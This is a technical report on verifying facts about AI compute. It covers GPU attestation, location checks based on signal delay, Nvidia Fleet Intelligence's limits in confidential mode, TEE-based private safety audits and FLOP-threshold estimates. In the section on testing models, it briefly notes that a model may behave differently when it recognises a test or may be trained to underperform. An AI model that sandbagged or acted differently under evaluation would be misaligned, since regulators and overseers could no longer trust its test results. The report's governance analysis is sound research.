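The table starts with facts about the hardware and moves through facts about the tenant's work to the tenant's identity.

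| Claim | Evidence | Can current Nvidia GPUs sign it? | Whom the regulator must also trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and unaltered | Certificates and firmware measurements | Yes, except for physical tampering | Nvidia; inspectors |
| It is in a given place | Timed replies to servers at known locations | They can sign the reply, but not the location | Whoever runs those servers |
| It belongs to a given cluster | Reports from every chip, plus network records | Partly, within one server or rack | The operator |
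| It did a given amount of computing | A protected counter, or chip numbers and rental times | No | The operator |
| The work was training or inference | Measurements of the software, or power and network readings | No | The processor maker; whoever examined the software |
| The tenant trained or tested a given model under a rule | Training records, or a checking program's answer | No | The same parties, and whoever wrote the test |
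| The tenant is, or is not, a certain company | Company registers, contracts and payments | No | The operator; company registries |

### Whether the chip is genuine

The GPU's existing report supports most of this claim, because a tenant needs the same facts. Like the tenant, a regulator would have to trust Nvidia's certificates and its list of approved measurements.

Physical changes are harder to detect. An opened and rewired chip could still report the right measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* groups attackers by their resources. Companies dodging fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Better-funded groups could disturb a chip's voltage or read the signals that leak from it. A government laboratory could edit the circuits with an ion beam, but only one chip at a time. Ansari concludes that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof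 if tampering leaves traces that an inspector could find later, the standard nuclear inspectors use. That is reasonable for large stocks of chips if inspectors can enter the buildings that hold them.

Regulators also need a registry of every chip sold and its buyer, which tenants can do without. A smuggled H100 is genuine hardware, so its attestation report would pass a tenant's check. Only the registry would show that the chip's holder is not its recorded buyer.

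### Where the chip is

GPS doesn't work well for this purpose. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake. Most proposals instead measure how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock.
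2. The GPU signs the nonce and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so the distance *d* to the GPU is at most:

*d* ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2 km

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the GPU within 1,500 km of the landmark.

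The true distance is usually much shorter. Light travels at only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, cables take detours, and the network equipment and the GPU's own signing add time. If a GPU is 200 km from a landmark, along 300 km of cable, the signal's round trip takes 3 milliseconds. If everything else takes 4 milliseconds, the reply arrives after 7, which shows only that the GPU is within 1,050 km of the landmark. For a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out Hainan in southern China, about 1,900 km away, but it would not distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, which is about 300 km away. Several landmarks narrow the area, because the GPU must lie where all their circles overlap.

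An operator can delay a GPU's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so as long as the signing key stays inside the GPU, the operator can make the GPU look farther away than it is but not nearer. A regulator could tighten the estimate by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, but then an operator with a radio link, which is faster, could make a distant GPU look closer than it is.

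These limits matter less for the Chip Security Act, which is concerned with whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. To check that, a regulator often needs only to rule out distant places. To prove which building a chip is in, the regulator would need a landmark in or near the building and a GPU that responds very quickly. The regulator must also be sure of the landmark's position and clock, so an operator shouldn't run the landmarks that check its own chips.

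Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, using servers on Google's cloud, but gives no measured error. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects the system to need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relies on an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who expect several dozen landmarks to be enough and put the total below $1 million over several years. Much of the difference comes from the number of landmarks, which depends on how precisely the regulator wants to verify a chip's location. Both estimates are tiny compared with the value of the chips. Nvidia already offers location checks through Fleet Intelligence.

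### Which cluster it belongs to

Regulators care about clusters because large training runs need many chips working together, and because the US rule counts linked data centres as one. Nvidia's attestation covers at most the chips in one server, or in one rack with Vera Rubin.

For anything larger, a regulator could collect reports from every group, count the distinct chips and add up their TPP. If 95 servers each return eight valid H100 reports, the operator has about enough computing power to reach the threshold in the US rule. The reports do not show how much of that computing power goes to Chinese customers or whether two buildings share their work. For that, the regulator needs the operator's allocation records and network plans, and perhaps a visit to confirm them.

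What counts as a cluster is also becoming less clear. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. One proposal is to build chips that exchange data quickly only with an approved set of partners, and at less than 1 gigabyte per second with anything else. No such chip exists, and training methods that need little communication would make the limit less effective.

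### How much computing it did

For a small tenant, a regulator can often put a ceiling on the total without looking at the work. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ ordinary 8-bit operations per second. A tenant that rents eight of them for 30 days therefore cannot exceed:

8 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 1/240 of the EU's threshold, whatever the tenant was running. The GPUs can sign statements of their identity and model. The operator has to supply the rental dates, and the regulator must assume that the tenant isn't using more chips elsewhere.

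That assumption is the weak point, because a developer can split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis that uses BLOOM as an example. BLOOM is an openly released language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

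A large tenant could easily have enough capacity to cross the threshold, so a ceiling would not show whether it had done so. The regulator would need a count of the operations performed. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links, and RAND researchers suggest adapting them for governance. But on present hardware, confidential mode turns these counters off, so a chip that hides a tenant's work cannot also sign the readings a regulator would want. Even when they are on, the counters are a poor basis for enforcement, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and exposes them through firmware.

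Researchers have proposed purpose-built counters instead. One design scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of the chip when a computing allowance runs out. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that a block that small could also resist physical attacks. Another design, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. This processor would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

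The EU's threshold applies to each model, but even a perfect counter would only give a total for each chip. Someone would still have to decide which operations count toward which model, and failed experiments and shared components make that partly a legal question.

### What the work was

A GPU multiplies large tables of numbers both when training a model and when running it, and its attestation report does not distinguish the two. Power and network readings can help, and one set of classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. In those tests, nobody was trying to disguise the work.

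A measurement of the software is stronger evidence. If the CPU's report shows that a virtual machine started with a known system, and that system can only load a fixed model and answer requests, the regulator can conclude that the work was inference. This conclusion depends on Intel's or AMD's root of trust as well as Nvidia's, and on someone having examined the system closely enough to know what it cannot do. The regulator could conclude much less from a measurement of a general-purpose training system.

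Claims about a particular model need even more. A regulator might want proof that a developer ran a safety test and got a certain result, or kept a banned dataset out of training. A hash can tie the test to one exact file of weights. But fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, changes the file and its hash, and often costs less than 1% of the original training. The regulator then has to decide whether the new file still counts as the model that passed. Methods for proving such facts privately exist mainly as research designs, and each needs trusted software around the chip.

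The legal demand for these claims is fairly weak so far. As Ansari points out in *Beyond Training*, the EU's threshold does not count computing used after training, although running a model for longer on each question can make it more capable. The US rule, however, already depends on one fact about a workload. If a Chinese online shop rents 800 H100s, the operator may need to know whether the chips are running a recommendation system, which is exempt, or something else. In confidential mode the operator cannot see the workload, so it would have to take the customer's word, or the customer would have to let a checking program confirm the exempt use.

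### Who the tenant is

Most of the US rule depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a chip cannot determine. If an investor from Shenzhen buys the tenant in the running example, the tenant now has a Chinese ultimate parent, but the GPUs, firmware and software stay the same, so the measurements do too.

A tenant could prove that it holds a company's private key by signing a message with it. The certificate issuer would vouch that the key belongs to the company, and ownership records would identify the company's parent. An operator could also include a statement about its customer in a signed report. The signed report would establish who made the statement and when, which might help in court, but the statement would be only as accurate as the operator's own checks.

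The rule therefore places the duty on people. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its demand for "robust due diligence" on customers, including direct and indirect ownership by persons in the countries concerned. Shell companies make that difficult. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described smuggling cases to Transformer in which a shell company or distributor in a third country often imported the GPUs legally, someone relabelled them and shipped them to China, and the company disappeared. A Chinese firm could use a similar front to rent GPUs. Confidential mode does little to hinder these checks, because it hides the tenant's data from the operator but not the tenant's name, its contract or who pays.

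### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 survey, covers 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor chips and computing, six verify claims, and seven enforce rules. Ansari also rates how ready they are. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have at least a working prototype, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms appear more than once because Ansari rates their simple and advanced versions separately.

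| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative operators; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; on-site inspection; cloud companies' control over access; export controls; licensing based on reports; monitoring of chip factories |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks; location by signal delay; chip registries; attestation using existing commercial TEEs; workload classification that resists evasion; detection of AI work from power and other signals; external limits on cluster size; broad controls on chip production |
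| Requires R&D | On-chip counting of operations; tamper-resistant location hardware; attestation of workloads in TEEs; proof of training; guarantee processors; attestation that withstands a hostile state; off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs by several parties; on-chip networking limits; political acceptance of remote disabling |

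Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. When a second person re-rated seven mechanisms for *Beyond Training*, which uses the same four levels, the two raters agreed on five and differed by one level on the other two.

A regulator could use almost everything in the top row without a chip's signature, because it relies on records, readings or visits. The nearest opportunities for signed evidence are location by signal delay and attestation with existing TEEs.

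One reason behind the ratings is out of date. Ansari puts workload attestation under "requires R&D" mainly because, according to an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, confidential computing on GPUs does not support work that spans several of them. Blackwell's eight-GPU servers now support this.

The rating still looks right for a frontier training run, which may use thousands of GPUs, because nobody has shown attestation and confidential mode working together at that scale. But Ansari's advice to use TEEs only for single-GPU tasks is now too cautious. In Confidential.ai's benchmark, one Blackwell server ran a large model in confidential mode with little loss of speed, so the hardware for a private safety test of such a model is already commercially available.

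## One root used for both purposes in Nvidia's products

Nvidia already uses one root of trust for both purposes. A tenant relies on it when checking a GPU before releasing a key, and an operator can rely on it to show an export auditor that its GPUs are genuine. The operator's check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia offers free to owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Fleet Intelligence attests only GPUs that are outside confidential mode. The same Blackwell GPU can therefore sign for a tenant and an auditor at different times, but Nvidia documents no way for Fleet Intelligence to attest it while a confidential tenant is using it.

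### From optional monitoring to an export requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as optional software for tracking power use, temperature and errors across a fleet of GPUs. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read the GPUs' settings but not change them. Nvidia said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It told Wccftech that the software could indicate which country a chip was operating in. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, said this could help stop the smuggling of Blackwell chips into countries such as China.

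The service became generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the GPU clouds Lambda and IREN. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The requirement of 30 November covers all neoclouds outside the United States.

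Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than the company runs in its own DGX Cloud, and it has not said how many of the covered GPUs send signed evidence as well as telemetry. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia also did not say when the requirement starts, which GPU generations it covers, what happens to operators that refuse, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

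Nvidia has leverage that most regulators lack, because it can refuse to sell an operator more chips. International Computer Concepts sales executive Richard Rudometkin told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the company, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

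Nvidia doesn't treat the software as sufficient and will keep checking chips in person at customers' sites after delivery. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the chief executive concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

### How an integrity check works

Suppose the eight GPUs in the running example are B200s, from the Blackwell generation, and the operator has not rented them out yet. An integrity check then works like this:

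1. The operator applies to Nvidia for access. Once approved, it installs a program called the agent on the server, with administrator rights, and enrols the server using a token from Nvidia.
2. The agent reads the GPUs through Nvidia's driver and sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud.
3. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent requests measurements from the GPUs, which sign them.
4. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail.
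5. The result appears on the operator's dashboard and in an inventory report that the operator can download.

According to Nvidia's launch post, the check uses technology from the company's confidential computing products, and the signatures rely on certificates in the GPU "based on NVIDIA root of trust". In step 3, the agent uses Nvidia's Attestation SDK, a software toolkit. Nvidia also provides this toolkit to tenants, with separate instructions for GPUs in confidential virtual machines and GPUs in ordinary use. The identity key in the chip's fuses therefore probably backs both kinds of report, though Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence does not mention the key.

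The agent's code is open source, so operators can see what it collects. Nvidia says this includes power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and errors from the GPUs, and processor, disk and network activity from the server. Version 1.3.0 turned off monitoring of individual GPU processes by default, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The service keeps its data for 365 days unless the customer changes that setting. An operator can have the agent write to local files instead of sending telemetry out, but Nvidia's service would then have no data for an audit report.

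### Where the attestation stops

Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the guide for Red Hat and related versions of Linux, limits Fleet Intelligence's attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs and says that it "applies to non-CC mode systems". Hopper GPUs can send telemetry but get no attestation. *DEB Installation*, the guide for Ubuntu, gives the same limits. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November did not lift either limit.

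| GPU generation | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Telemetry for the operator, without attestation | Attestation for the tenant |
| Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Telemetry and attestation for the operator | Attestation for the tenant |

The top row matters if the new requirement covers Hopper. An H100 can sign a report for a confidential tenant, but Fleet Intelligence does not use that ability. A neocloud that owns only H100s would therefore have to show auditors serial numbers read from the GPUs by software on its own servers. Those numbers help match a list of chips against sales records, but they are much weaker evidence than a signature.

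With Blackwell, an operator loses integrity checks on GPUs when it accepts a confidential tenant. Nvidia's reference design for confidential containers puts every GPU in a server into confidential mode, so a single tenant can remove all eight from the checks. The checks will cover less of the fleet as confidential mode becomes more popular. If an operator has 100 such servers and rents 30 of them to confidential tenants, it loses signed evidence for 240 of its 800 GPUs.

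### When the tenant takes over the GPUs

Suppose the tenant starts its confidential virtual machine on the server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the operator's agent depends on Nvidia's driver to reach the GPUs. The driver that controls these eight GPUs now runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, which holds the keys for communicating with them. The agent can still read the server's processor, disks and network connections, but it should no longer be able to get measurements from the GPUs. Nvidia does not describe this case, so this conclusion is an inference from how the agent and confidential mode work.

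Much the same happens when an operator assigns whole GPUs to an ordinary virtual machine, because the driver moves into the virtual machine there too. But in that case the tenant could install the agent, and the limit on confidential mode would not apply.

While the confidential job is running, there are four possible ways to get information about the GPUs:

| Who asks, and how | What they can get |
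|---|---|
| The operator, with the agent on the host | Details of the server, but no signed GPU report |
| The operator, through the management controller | Possibly the type and number of GPUs; Nvidia documents no signed report in confidential mode |
| The tenant, with the agent inside the virtual machine | Perhaps some telemetry, but no supported attestation |
| The tenant, with the Attestation SDK | A signed GPU report, which the tenant can share or keep |

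The management controller is worth considering because it works independently of the driver. A newer version of Nvidia's *Get inventory report* adds it as a second source of inventory data. Reports from either source can include the GPU type and count, a location and a "verification check". But the verification field could be empty or read "Unsupported", and Nvidia does not explain whether the controller can obtain a signature. Confidential mode also restricts the controller to anonymous information about a card's health, from which an auditor could not identify the chip that had answered.

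Nvidia's *Attestation* describes how software inside the tenant's confidential environment collects GPU evidence for key release. The tenant can therefore already get the evidence the auditor needs, and could share it with the operator. But Nvidia's announced requirement applies to neoclouds, so it doesn't oblige the tenant to share the evidence.

If the tenant stays for 90 days, the operator has a signed result from just before the rental and can get another just after it, but about 90 daily checks in between are missing. Fleet Intelligence records the time of each server's last integrity check, so an auditor can see the gap. The later result would show that the operator still had the GPUs when the rental ended, which is useful against smuggling because a smuggled chip usually doesn't come back. But if the rental lasted two years, the auditor would have to wait two years for that result.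 Until then, an operator that had sold the GPUs could claim that a confidential tenant was using them.

The operator could fill the gap by switching confidential mode off once a day. But each switch needs a reset, which would stop the tenant's job and force the tenant to attest the machine and load its weights again. The second condition for a shared root is meant to rule out this choice between secrecy and compliance.

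A site visit avoids this problem. An inspector can see the server and match its parts to the sales records without touching the tenant's data. The operator can also show its rental contract and payments. That may be enough for eight GPUs, but visits are slow and expensive for an operator with thousands of GPUs in several countries. Each visit also shows only where the chips were that day.

### What an auditor receives

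Even for GPUs outside confidential mode, the inventory report mixes signed facts with readings and estimates. Nvidia's original reference for the report lists the fields, whose sources differ as follows:

| Entry in the report | Where it comes from | Does the GPU's signature support it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model and device identifier, in the attestation result | The GPU's certificates and signed report | Yes |
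| Whether the firmware matches Nvidia's values | Nvidia's check of the signed measurements | Yes, if Nvidia checked correctly |
| GPU serial numbers, in the general inventory | The agent, probably through the driver | No |
| IP addresses | The server and its network | No |
| Compute zone | The operator | No |
| City, country and coordinates | Apparently an estimate by Nvidia's service | No sign that it does |

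A compute zone is a label for machines in the same place, such as a data centre or a country. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone. Version 1.3.0 also let the agent set the zone. Either way, the label is the operator's claim about where the machine is. An operator could move a server from Malaysia to China and leave it labelled "Kuala Lumpur".

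The report has fields for the machine's city, country and coordinates, but Nvidia's reference does not explain where those values come from. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates the server's position by combining readings from the server with communication delays. According to CSET, as reported by Voltgrid News, delay-based methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify most countries but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

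It matters whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If only the server replies, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance to the server, and someone must still show that the GPU is inside it. On Hopper, where Fleet Intelligence has no attestation, the location estimate presumably relies on the server. Nvidia has not published enough to show whether the GPU signs the reply on Blackwell.

The operator can download the report as a digitally signed spreadsheet. Nvidia's service signs it with a key that belongs to the company, not to any GPU. The auditor can check the signature with Nvidia's command-line tool and its own copy of the public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has edited the spreadsheet since Nvidia issued it, so the auditor can tell if the operator changed "China" to "Malaysia" before handing it over. The signature does not show whether Nvidia's estimate was right.

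The report also leaves out the GPU's original signed evidence. Its documented fields include results, such as whether the signature was valid and whether the nonce matched, but not the signed measurements themselves. The auditor also has no documented way to choose the nonce. Fleet Intelligence therefore follows the passport model. In a BIS audit, the auditor would have to trust Nvidia as the verifier, although Nvidia also made the chips and may have sold them to the operator. To check the chip's signature independently, an auditor would need the evidence that the Attestation SDK collects.

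### Software, policy or hardware?

Nvidia does not explain why Fleet Intelligence can't attest GPUs in confidential mode. For Blackwell, the root of trust is probably not the obstacle, because the GPU already signs reports for tenants in that mode. Confidential mode deliberately closes the operator's path to the GPU, because the operator's software could otherwise use it to attack the tenant. Nvidia could offer another path for attestation while still keeping the operator out, so the current limit seems to come from software and product policy.

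Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper GPUs in either mode, even though they can sign reports in confidential mode. This may be because the H100's hardware or firmware cannot produce suitable reports outside confidential mode, or because Nvidia decided not to support an older generation. The only GPU requirement in the Attestation SDK's instructions for use outside confidential mode is "a supported NVIDIA GPU", with no generations named, so a hardware limit remains possible.

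On Blackwell, a small program inside the tenant's virtual machine could probably close the gap without new chips:

1. The auditor sends a nonce to the operator, which passes it to the tenant's virtual machine.
2. The program asks each of the eight GPUs for a report containing that nonce.
3. The program returns the signed reports through the operator, and the auditor has them verified.

The reports would identify the GPUs and their state without containing the tenant's weights, code or prompts. Nvidia's confidential containers already include software that collects GPU evidence, so most of the remaining work seems to be accepting outside requests and limiting what the program may return. Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement on a busy eight-GPU server.

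The arrangement needs the tenant's cooperation, which a rental contract could require. It would also make locating the chips a little harder, because a reply that passes through a busy virtual machine takes longer. An extra 5 milliseconds would add 750 km to the GPU's maximum possible distance.

A signed report obtained through the management controller would avoid both the tenant's software and the host's driver. That would suit an auditor better, because the auditor could keep checking a GPU that was idle or whose tenant refused to help. But Nvidia would have to let the controller request an identifiable report in confidential mode, which might require changes to the GPU's firmware. Tenants would also want proof that the operator could use this channel only to request reports.

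## Proving a fact about a workload without showing the workload

A regulator cannot learn from an attestation report whether the tenant's model passed a safety test or how much computing went into training it. The tenant could settle such questions by handing over its weights and training records, but it rents confidential hardware to keep those private. A checking program that runs inside the TEE and releases only the answer to an agreed question may let the tenant settle them without revealing the weights or records.

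### How a checking program works

Suppose the regulator wants to know how often the tenant's language model gives harmful answers to 500 test prompts. The tenant won't release the weights. The regulator won't release the prompts, because the tenant could train the model to do well on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for this situation. Slightly simplified, and with GPUs added, it works like this:

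1. The two sides agree on the source code of a checking program. Each side builds the program from that code and hashes the result, so both know which hash to expect later.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the program, with the GPUs attached. The program generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. The hardware produces an attestation report that covers the system software, the program's hash, the state of the GPUs and the new public key. Both sides check it.
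4. The tenant encrypts its weights so that only the holder of the private key can read them. The regulator does the same with its prompts.
5. The program decrypts and hashes both files, runs the model on the prompts and calculates one score.
6. The processor signs the score together with the three hashes and the regulator's nonce *n*:

   report = Sign(*h*(program), *h*(weights), *h*(prompts), score, *n*)

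7. The virtual machine shuts down, and nothing stays in its memory.

The regulator learns the score, which program produced it, and which file of weights the program used. The hash also lets the regulator recognise the same file if the tenant later offers that model to the public.

On Hopper and Blackwell, the signature in step 6 depends on Intel's or AMD's root of trust as well as Nvidia's.

### What each side has to inspect first

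The hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. A program that always returned "pass" would still produce a valid signature. The regulator therefore has to read the code and check that the score measures what the rule is about.

The tenant reads the same code to check that it releases nothing except the score, even through error messages or log files. Keeping the score short limits the damage if the tenant misses something. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, take up about 15 gigabytes, or 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits. A dishonest program that hid 32 bits of them in each score would need nearly four billion runs to copy the model. But 32 bits are enough to reveal a small secret, such as whether the training data includes a particular company's files, so the tenant should also limit which questions the regulator can ask and how often.

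Sometimes the test code is secret as well as the prompts. Schnabl and colleagues run such code in a sandbox, a closed compartment inside the TEE, and release only a single combined result. The tenant then inspects the sandbox instead of the test code.

Both sides also need to examine the system around the program:

- Two containers on the same machine can have identical attestations while running different software, because the launch measurements don't cover them, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. If the checking program arrives after launch, the measured system has to hash it and add the hash to the report.
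- In Kubernetes, the usual software for managing containers, an administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. *EnclaveX* closes this gap by giving keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and by disabling copies of the machine's memory.
- Eisoldt (2025), in *SoK*, examined the leading clouds' confidential computing services and found that every major provider keeps control of critical parts of the trusted software. Some also intervene in the attestation process. A tenant and a regulator that accept a provider's standard set-up may be trusting the operator after all.

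### Testing a model without seeing it

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that runs on ordinary processors without GPUs. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The protocol worked, but the model produced only 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 matches a comparison between the GPU and a processor without an enclave, where the same work cost $2.61.

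The TEE itself therefore only about doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest. The researchers expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. That estimate now looks too high, because an audit of this kind mostly consists of running a model, and Confidential.ai's Blackwell server ran one in confidential mode with a performance loss of a few per cent.

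To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the researchers compressed it to four bits per weight. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full model on a GPU, although other settings also differed. Their protocol includes an optional first stage in which a TEE compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions. The statement shows where the compressed model came from, but the regulator still has to decide whether its score accurately reflects the full model's performance. With eight Blackwell GPUs in one protected group, many models would no longer need compressing.

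A correctly calculated score can still mislead if the test is poor or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is a very difficult open problem to design tests that still work when a developer has trained its model to underperform. Running the test inside a TEE does not help solve this problem.

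### Recording how a model was made

A regulator may also care about a model's history, such as which data the tenant trained it on. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on one H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine, that signs statements about each stage of a model's life. For each operation, the system hashes the inputs and outputs and puts the hashes in the signed report. For training, the report covers the dataset, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights.

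Matching hashes link separate records. If one record shows that model M was trained on dataset D, and another shows that M got a certain test score, the regulator can connect the score to the data without seeing either D or M.

Large datasets cause a problem, because they don't fit into protected memory. They stay on the operator's disks, where the operator could change a record after the system has hashed it. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. But training software picks records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would come out differently each time. The researchers instead turn each record into a number and multiply the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime:

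dataset hash = *h*(*d*₁) × *h*(*d*₂) × … × *h*(*dₖ*) mod *q*

If three records have the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and *q* = 11, multiplying them in any order gives 105 mod 11 = 6. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime. It also attaches each record's position to the record before hashing, so the operator can't swap two records undetected.

The researchers compared running times with and without this record-keeping. Both sets of runs used a TDX machine, so the figures leave out any time added by confidential mode itself. The first three rows are for datasets kept on disk.

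| Operation | Without records | With records | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A single proof of inference with Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts with the same model | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

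Most of the extra time for the single inference comes from hashing 15 gigabytes of weights beforehand. In a session, that time is spread across all the answers. Producing the processor's and the GPU's reports took about a second in total, so even hourly attestation would add very little time to a long job on one GPU.

The experiment is small by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the training run used one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave physical attacks out of their threat model.

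### Attested inference

A good test result is useful only if the tenant deploys the model that passed. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the TEE that serves the public fetches the audit result from a public log and loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in that result. It then signs each answer together with the prompt and the model's hash. A user who gets a harmful answer could show the regulator that it came from the approved model.

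*EnclaveX* provides a similar check on current hardware, an H200 GPU with Intel TDX. A component of the measured system hashes the running application, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches the tenant's policy. The application check had no measurable effect on speed, but confidential mode and TDX together changed throughput by 63% relative to an unprotected machine when the model handled one request at a time, and by 35% when it handled 64.

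Checking only a model's weights can miss important changes in its behaviour, because developers often make such changes with an adapter, a small extra file that leaves the original weights and their hash untouched. AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with other software, also depend on prompts and tools from several companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built for AMD processors and H100s that combines the hashes of the agent's code, model and adapters into one identity, and records the agent's actions in a log that reveals tampering. A regulator using such a system would have to say which of these parts a developer can change without seeking new approval.

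### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The tenant could publish a value that commits it to one set of weights, run the safety test, and produce a proof that the score came from those weights. The regulator would check the proof with ordinary software, without having to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, or worry that someone had opened a chip and extracted its key.

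This kind of proof is very slow for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network from 2014. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Their own system added 24 minutes to the entire GPT-2 run. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from a regulator, but the machine that creates the proof has to read them, so a tenant on rented hardware would still want a TEE to hide them from the operator. A proof also can't guarantee that its inputs are true. Allen and colleagues make this point about trusted computing generally, which can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website but not that the report was right.

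A less demanding way to reduce reliance on one chip maker is to run the same audit on several makers' TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this, but note that one broken TEE is then enough to leak the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for the last step of a check, which is adding up a few thousand signed totals and comparing the sum with a limit. That step takes far less computation than training a network, so proving it would probably be practical.

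### Has a training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP?

Suppose a larger tenant rents 1,000 H100s to train a language model with 100 billion parameters, and the regulator wants to know whether the run has passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training uses 40% of each GPU's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, then:

1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2.53 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 293 days

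Nobody needs a checking program for a short rental, because 1,000 H100s would take 58 days to reach the threshold even at full speed on 8-bit numbers.

For a longer one, the program needs a count. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, but the training software knows the size of the model and how many tokens it has processed. For most language models, a standard estimate is:

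training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

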